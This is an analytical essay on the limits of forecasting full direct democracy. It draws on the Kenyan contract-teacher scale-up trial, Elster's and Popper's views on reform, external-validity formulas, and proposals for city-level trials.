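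Low turnout could matter more in a direct democracy that has no legislature. If only 20% of people vote on a badly drafted law, a parliament can fix it the following month. Without a parliament, fixing it takes another popular vote, which might also draw only 20%. Studying low turnout in one country and the lack of a legislature in another might therefore not show what happens when a country has both.

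Wiens (2017) objects in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* that Gaus assigns every society a score for justice without showing how anyone would justify that score. Stone (2020), in *Ideal Theory*, calls the model "badly flawed" and says it doesn't correspond to any contemporary theory of justice. These objections are serious for Gaus's claims about justice, but a forecast of stability doesn't need a score for justice. Wiens also has some sympathy with Gaus's doubt that we can predict how unfamiliar societies would work.

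A bigger problem is how to measure distance. Gaus accepts that people with different perspectives will disagree about which societies are similar. Full direct democracy looks close to Switzerland if we compare how citizens vote, but far from it if we count the institutions that Switzerland would have to abolish. A critic who calls the system distant therefore has to say which institutions would affect each other in ways that nobody has observed.

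Distance in time also makes prediction harder. Ben Jones (2022), in *Ideal Theory as Faith*, argues that defending an ideal society requires showing that its principles will suit the people who eventually live in it. Because such a society is probably generations away, we would need accurate predictions about science, technology, economics and politics in the distant future. Jones concludes that no defence of an ideal society succeeds, because we can't make those predictions.

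Jones's main evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments showed that accuracy falls towards chance when people predict events five years ahead. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that several strategies made volunteers' forecasts more accurate in tournaments that American intelligence agencies funded between 2011 and 2015. But Jones notes that even the best forecasters can't reliably predict more than generalities about society ten years ahead.

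One could object that a political theorist may need only general predictions, such as that people will still disagree about religion, and not specific ones, such as who will win an election in 2050. Jones answers that many small surprises can add up to a large change, and that a single invention can alter what people think is right. The printing press, for example, helped create the idea of a free press.

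Jones also criticises Gaus's alternative, an open society in which groups try out different ideals and learn from each other. Early successes attract attention and money, and sometimes turn out years later to have been mistakes. The political theorist Jon Elster similarly worried that small, short trials can mislead us about large, lasting reforms.

A country could introduce full direct democracy next year with existing technology, so Jones's argument is weaker against a forecast of its first few votes than against a forecast of how it would work in thirty years.

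### When a forecast deserves trust

McFadden and the auction designers shared several advantages. They had measured choices close to the ones they wanted to predict. They were forecasting only a few years ahead, for people who mostly knew what they wanted, and each new arrangement was small compared with the society around it. Two successes are too few to prove that these conditions matter, but the failures give some reason to think so. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a good forecast, since the forecasters for the ten railways in Pickrell's study had much the same advantages as McFadden had with BART.

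Swiss and American voters already vote directly on laws, and their choices are the closest data we have to full direct democracy. From these data we can predict roughly how many people would vote on a controversial tax, and perhaps how they would vote. But the Swiss answer about ten national questions a year, and a nation without a parliament might have more than a hundred. Extrapolating that far is risky, as the attempts to extend Vermont's attendance figures to a large city showed. No survey covers what would happen if campaigners had to write every law a country needed.

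How far ahead a forecast has to look depends on the kind of stability it predicts. We would know within a year or two whether voters had passed a budget that added up, and within a few more whether they kept reversing their decisions. It could take decades to learn whether participation lasts or the constitution survives. By 420 BC, Athenian democracy had lasted almost ninety years and an Athenian could have expected it to continue, but the first coup came nine years later.

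People's preferences are more settled in some areas than others. A commuter knows how annoying a twenty-minute wait is, and a phone company can pay analysts to value a licence. But many voters have no opinion on a bill until the campaign begins, and then they take guidance from parties and other groups. Those groups might change if there were no seats to win. Models that start from fixed preferences, as McKelvey's theorem does, can't predict what voters would come to want. They are more useful for familiar questions that come up repeatedly, as the Swiss Covid-19 law did.

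Full direct democracy fails the last condition. BART carried about 6% of trips to work, and if the forecast had been wrong, people would still have had their cars. The FCC could collect the money from its auctions and change the rules between sales, and the bidders couldn't vote to overrule it. A national vote on every law would change the work of parties, lobbyists, officials and courts, and those changes would affect how people voted. Voters might also be able to change the voting rules. A country could keep the experiment small by letting citizens decide everything in one area, such as transport, and leaving the rest to parliament, but that would test a different system.

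Some predictions avoid these problems because they need only arithmetic. We can calculate how long it would take to read every law, or how unlikely a voter is to cast the deciding vote, even if no one has tried the system. But we still need a model of behaviour to predict whether citizens would respond by giving up, following endorsements or letting software vote for them.

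## Whether results from small trials hold for a whole country

A country could try full direct democracy in a few towns and watch how citizens respond, instead of modelling their response. But a reform that works in a few places can fail when a government adopts it everywhere. Researchers saw signs of this in a reform of primary schools in Kenya.

### Contract teachers in Kenya

In 2009 the Kenyan government planned to hire extra teachers on short contracts outside the civil service. These teachers would cost less than permanent staff, and schools could replace any who taught badly. In earlier trials in western Kenya and India, pupils had learned more when their school got a contract teacher.

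Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested whether the government could get the same results as a charity. They chose 192 crowded primary schools across all eight provinces and randomly assigned them to three groups of 64. The charity World Vision managed a contract teacher at each school in the first group, the government did so in the second, and the third got no extra teacher. The charity and the government used identical contracts, which paid $67 or $121 a month, while a civil-service teacher earned $261 on average. The trial ran for 17 months from June 2010.

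| | World Vision's schools | Government's schools |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in test scores, adjusted for scores before the trial | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Gain in test scores, unadjusted | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Average delay in paying teachers | 2.1 months | 3.0 months |
| Teachers whose school had a monitoring visit | 96% | 85% |
| Teachers who felt that the union represented them | 15% | 38% |

The gains are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. A gain of 0.18 would move a pupil in the middle of the range ahead of about 57% of pupils. A gain of 0.02 is too small to distinguish from zero.

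The union's response seems to have been part of the problem. Four months into the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union sued, went on strike and demanded permanent jobs for them, and in September 2011 the government agreed. The deal didn't cover the teachers in the trial, but those who worked for the government may have expected permanent jobs anyway, which would have given them less reason to work hard for a renewed contract. Bold and colleagues estimate that the conflict explains about half the gap between the government's schools and the charity's. Their estimate compares teachers who had contact with the union or the national programme with teachers who didn't, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

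The main finding also depends on adjusting for earlier scores. Without that adjustment, the gap is only 0.03 and could easily be due to chance. The adjustment is reasonable, because the government's schools happened to start with higher scores. Nobody tested the pupils of the 18,000 teachers, so we don't know how well the national programme worked.

The government may also have adopted the wrong version. The trial varied the pay, who did the hiring and whether school committees were trained to supervise the teacher. Government schools with higher pay, central hiring and trained committees gained 0.53 standard deviations, but the national programme left out the training. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* suggests that the government needed central control while the charity could rely on local oversight. That is plausible, but each of these combinations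 was tested in only four schools.

Full direct democracy would probably face much stronger opposition than the contract teachers did. The village ballots in Indonesia and Afghanistan threatened few people outside the villages. Abolishing a parliament would end its members' careers and remove most of the parties' reason to exist. Politicians and parties might tolerate a trial in one town but try hard to stop or undermine the national version.

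### Why theory and small trials can both mislead

Jon Elster argued in *The Possibility of Rational Politics* (1987) that we cannot predict the long-run effects of a large political change from theory or experience. Social scientists have many theories about parts of society, and each one works when the rest of society stays roughly the same. A small change over a short time may meet that condition, but a large change alters the rest of society too.

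Suppose that people who vote more often pay less attention to each vote, that campaigners spend more when voters pay less attention, and that heavy spending makes people distrust the results and stop voting. Each remaining vote then counts for more, which might make people pay attention again. Even if all four theories were right, we wouldn't know whether turnout would settle at 50% or 5%.

The usual reply is that we can learn by trial and error, continuing while things improve and stopping when they get worse. Elster agreed that this is a good way to avoid disasters, but he thought it would miss many valuable reforms because things can get worse before they get much better.

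Results from small trials may not hold for a whole country, partly because the parts of a reform may work only together. Elster's example was Eastern Europe in the 1980s, where markets for goods might disappoint without financial markets. Direct democracy could have the same problem. Suppose that 80 of every 100 laws a parliament writes do what their supporters intended. If citizens vote on every law but nobody checks the drafts, the number falls to 60. If a country keeps its parliament and adds a drafting council of citizens chosen by lot, the two bodies interfere with each other and the number falls to 78. With both popular votes and the council, but no parliament, it rises to 90, yet a country that tried the two changes one at a time would reject both.

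Local trials can also differ from general use. Elster noted that the first firms owned and run by their workers may attract unusually committed people, or unusually reckless ones. Banks may refuse to lend to them, or sympathisers may rescue them. People may work harder simply because they are part of an experiment, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. A worker-run firm might also do well by copying inventions from ordinary companies, which would be impossible if every firm were worker-run and none invented much.

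The first town to let its citizens decide everything would have advantages that a nation couldn't rely on. It would probably be full of people who enjoy politics, journalists would visit, and its residents could copy well-written bylaws from neighbouring towns that still had councils. Companies would also have less reason to spend heavily on a vote in one town than on one in California.

Early effects can also differ from lasting ones, because people's goals and habits adapt to new institutions. Turnout in the Five Star Movement's online ballots started high and then fell steeply, so a short trial would have greatly overstated long-term participation. But the first year of a direct democracy might also be its worst, because voters would still be learning which groups to trust and campaigners would still be learning to write laws. A country that gave up after a chaotic year might never learn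 whether the system would have improved.

Elster concluded that we would learn much only from large, long experiments. The Kenyan trial suggests that he was a little too pessimistic about small ones. Bold and colleagues' trial had only 128 contract teachers, but they let the government run half of the posts and so found problems that a charity's pilot would have missed. They were also lucky with the timing, because if the government had hired its 18,000 teachers two years later, the trial would have ended before the union went on strike.

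### Popper's case for changing one thing at a time

The philosopher Karl Popper drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar doubts about prediction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out his argument that nobody can forecast the course of history, because what people know affects what they do, and we can't predict what they will come to know without already knowing it.

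In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", which means changing one institution at a time, comparing the result with what we expected and correcting the mistakes. If planners rebuild a whole society at once and it goes badly, nobody can tell which of the thousands of changes did the damage. Planners may also blame the people instead of the plan and try to change them until they fit it, in which case no result can count against the plan. Popper thought a piecemeal reform could be as large as a change to the constitution, and he counted even opening a new shop as a small social experiment.

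Evans (2024) takes a modern version of this view and proposes testing new forms of democracy in clubs, churches, charities and communities where people choose to live together. Such trials are quick and cheap, and they may reveal an unexpected flaw before a whole country adopts the system. For example, other online organisations could learn from Beanstalk not to let a vote take effect immediately.

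The Swiss, who added one popular right at a time and dropped one that didn't work, are a good example of Popper's method. They avoided disaster, as Elster would also have expected. But after more than 150 years of small steps, they still have a parliament. Moving further toward a system without one might bring no improvement, or it might make things worse before making them better, and the Swiss record doesn't show which.

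The case for Popper's advice is strongest when a failure would be hard to undo. A government can end a failed school reform, though some children will have lost a year or two of good teaching. But if a country abolishes its parliament and can no longer agree on laws, it may also be unable to agree on the law that would bring parliament back.

### Justice as a guide

If only a large and long experiment would be informative, people need some reason to take part in it before they know how it will turn out. Elster thought this reason had to be justice. Women won the vote because they and their supporters found their exclusion degrading, not because someone showed that letting women vote would improve economic policy. People who think a reform is just will put up with the difficulties of introducing it, and its opponents find it hard to argue against in public.

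Elster used this idea to judge five economic proposals of the 1980s. He thought only one, letting workers run their own firms, had a simple argument from justice. He called the other four "engineering blueprints for Utopia" that nobody would fight for. For example, he thought people with jobs would see a guaranteed income for everyone as a way for others to live off their work.

A simple argument for direct democracy is that everyone who has to obey a law should have an equal say in making it. Elster said that the case for more participation must rest on justice and equality because the practical benefits are too uncertain. But there are several reasons not to use justice as the guide here.

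Justice depends partly on results. After the Swiss votes on citizenship applications, someone who cares about justice has to ask whether a national majority would treat minorities fairly, and answering that requires another prediction about an untried system. Denying citizens a direct vote on laws is also less obviously unjust than denying women the vote was, since citizens of a representative democracy already have equal votes for their representatives.

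Elster's forecasts about which reforms would succeed haven't been very accurate either. He dismissed four proposals, including a Swedish plan for funds that would gradually buy up profitable companies on behalf of their workers, though he mentions in a footnote that Sweden had already adopted a version of it. Meanwhile, almost forty years later, workers still don't run most large firms.

People who believe a system is just might be willing to try it and be patient with it, but their belief isn't evidence that voters will pass a budget that adds up. Elster warned that institutions designed for equal citizens could be disastrous in a very unequal society. He also predicted that a society would be unstable if it decided every issue by simple majority, because accidents of turnout or a few changed minds could reverse a narrow result. This is a theoretical prediction about a large change, the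 kind he said we couldn't make reliably. He is probably right about very close votes, but when millions vote, accidents of turnout mostly cancel out unless they favour one side.

### Carrying a result to a new population

It is easy to list reasons why a trial might not apply elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers do this because it makes them look prudent, and seldom say what would have to be true for a result to apply. They give an example in which researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know what it would do in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the answer is

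effect in the new population = the sum, over all types, of (effect found for that type) × (that type's share of the new population)

The same formula applies to towns. Suppose researchers choose by lot which towns in a trial let their citizens vote on the whole budget, and the effect on spending depends on the town's size. The figures are invented.

| Voters in each town | Change in spending under direct votes | Share of towns in the trial | Share of towns in a new region |
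|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | −10% | 60% | 10% |
| 3,000 | −6% | 30% | 30% |
| 30,000 | −2% | 10% | 60% |

The average effect in the trial is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 2, or an 8% cut. In the new region it is 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × 2, or a 4% cut. Using the trial's average for the new region would predict twice the real effect.

Now suppose the new population is a single nation of 30 million voters. The table needs a fourth row, with a share of 100% and an unknown effect. The other three rows have a share of zero, so the trial's results drop out of the calculation and the formula gives no answer.

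In the table, the spending cut shrinks by four percentage points each time the town becomes ten times as large. A nation of 30 million is three such steps beyond the largest towns, so if the pattern continued, spending would rise by 10%. If the effect levelled off above 30,000 voters, spending would fall by 2%. The trial fits both predictions equally well, just as Bryan's Vermont data fitted two curves that gave absurdly different attendance for a city of a million.

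Even if a nation consisted entirely of small towns, the formula could predict only what would happen if each town voted on its own budget, not if all the towns voted together on one budget.

Statisticians call the missing condition positivity. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) defines it as the requirement that everyone in the target population had a real chance of being in the study. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) gives a medical example in which researchers fit a model to data from adults and then use it for 16-year-olds. The accuracy of the model's predictions for them depends on assumptions that the adults' data can't confirm. Adding more towns to a trial doesn't solve this problem for a nation, because a nation could never be one of the towns. According to *Bayesian Propensity Score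 Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026), when positivity fails, researchers have to add assumptions or ask about a narrower population.

The formula can also be wrong for town sizes that the trial included. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers recorded people's language skills instead of their age. In the example, older people have better skills, but age changes the effect of the treatment. If New Yorkers learn languages earlier, they will be younger than Los Angeles residents with the same skills, so they will respond differently. Similarly, the number of voters in a town may be a stand-in for how well people know each other. A commuter suburb and an isolated valley can each have 3,000 voters, but only in the valley would most people know who wrote the budget proposal.

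Another mistake is to sort places by something that the reform changes. Suppose direct votes produce balanced budgets in towns with high turnout and deficits in towns with low turnout. We still couldn't predict balanced budgets for a country just because 80% of its people vote in parliamentary elections. The prediction would depend on turnout after the country started voting on everything, and nobody knows what that would be.

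Pearl and Bareinboim's method is to list every cause at work and mark the ones that might differ between the two populations. If all of them might differ, nothing carries over. Some causes probably don't differ for direct democracy. A secret ballot protects voters at least as well in a nation as in a village, and a page of law takes as long to read. But the influence of money and the chance of casting the deciding vote clearly change with size. We can therefore learn about some parts of the system from small trials, but not the overall effect.

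### A test in an online game

A member of an internet forum once proposed a much cheaper test. He would run a computer simulation of a country and ask other members to vote yes or no on its policies. Each player's vote would stand for a random interest group, and busy players could leave instructions for someone to vote on their behalf. The game would end in a war against a computer-controlled country. He would take a win to mean that direct democracy worked, and a loss to mean that the system should be changed or abandoned.

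Other members pointed out that the group was better informed than most people and that its members were much alike. The organiser replied that he would tell them very little about the simulation, and that if direct democracy failed even in such a uniform group, it would be unlikely to work in a more varied one. He conceded that a varied group might do better because it would have more ideas, but he thought one test was still better than none.

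A more serious problem is that there was no second game under different rules for comparison, so a win might only mean that the war was easy. One member asked whether they would also elect representatives and play again. Suppose that players would win 60% of games under a good system and 40% under a bad one. Someone who initially thought the system was equally likely to be good or bad should be only 60% sure that it was good after one win. To have a good chance of telling the two apart, the organiser would need nearly 100 games under each system.

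Winning a war is also a strange measure of whether a government works, and has little to do with any of the four senses of stability. The players would pay no taxes and lose nothing if their country collapsed. They also wouldn't control the agenda, because the organiser planned to write the questions himself, although he liked a suggestion to let the interest groups propose them. A later simulation, *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025), does compare different institutions, but its 17 participants are all software, and four of them play legislators.

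### What a better trial would need

A useful trial would include places much closer in size to a nation. A nation of 30 million voters is ten times the size of a region of three million, but a thousand times the size of a town of 30,000. The trial should also include cities of many sizes, to show whether anything gets worse as the electorate grows. Ordinary officials should run it, because enthusiasts might get better results than a government would.

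The trial would also need a comparison group. If 40 cities volunteered, a lottery could pick 20 to start immediately, while the other 20 kept their councils until the trial ended. All 40 volunteered, so a difference between the groups couldn't be due to enthusiasm. The results might still not apply to cities that would never have volunteered. Twenty cities in each group is also fairly few. If turnout typically varies by about 10 percentage points from city to city, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of nine points but would probably miss a difference of four. Testing Elster's point about packages would require giving only some cities a citizens' drafting council, which would make each group even smaller. A country would have too few large regions for such a comparison, so researchers would have to rely on how each region changed over time.

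Citizens in a trial would need to set taxes as well as spending, write the proposals themselves and live with the results. If the national government pays half the bills or bails out cities that overspend, we can't learn much from balanced budgets. Even with these powers, national law would settle many of the hardest questions, such as pensions and defence.

A city trial of two or three years would be too short, since interest in voting can take longer than that to fade. Twelve years would give the novelty time to wear off and would probably include a recession. But a city trial of any length couldn't show whether a national constitution would survive, because the country's courts and police would still be there to stop anyone from seizing power in the city.

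Finally, the cities would need a way back to an elected council. Voters rarely give up such powers, so the return should happen automatically after twelve years unless citizens vote to continue. It is harder to decide what to do if something goes wrong earlier. If a council can step in whenever voters make a mistake, voters have less reason to be careful, and the trial no longer shows how they would govern without a council. But if nobody can step in, a city might stop paying its nurses. A reasonable compromise is to list a few emergencies in advance, such as two months of unpaid wages, and to restore the council only if one of them happens. Researchers should then count that city as a failure, even if the council soon puts its finances in order.
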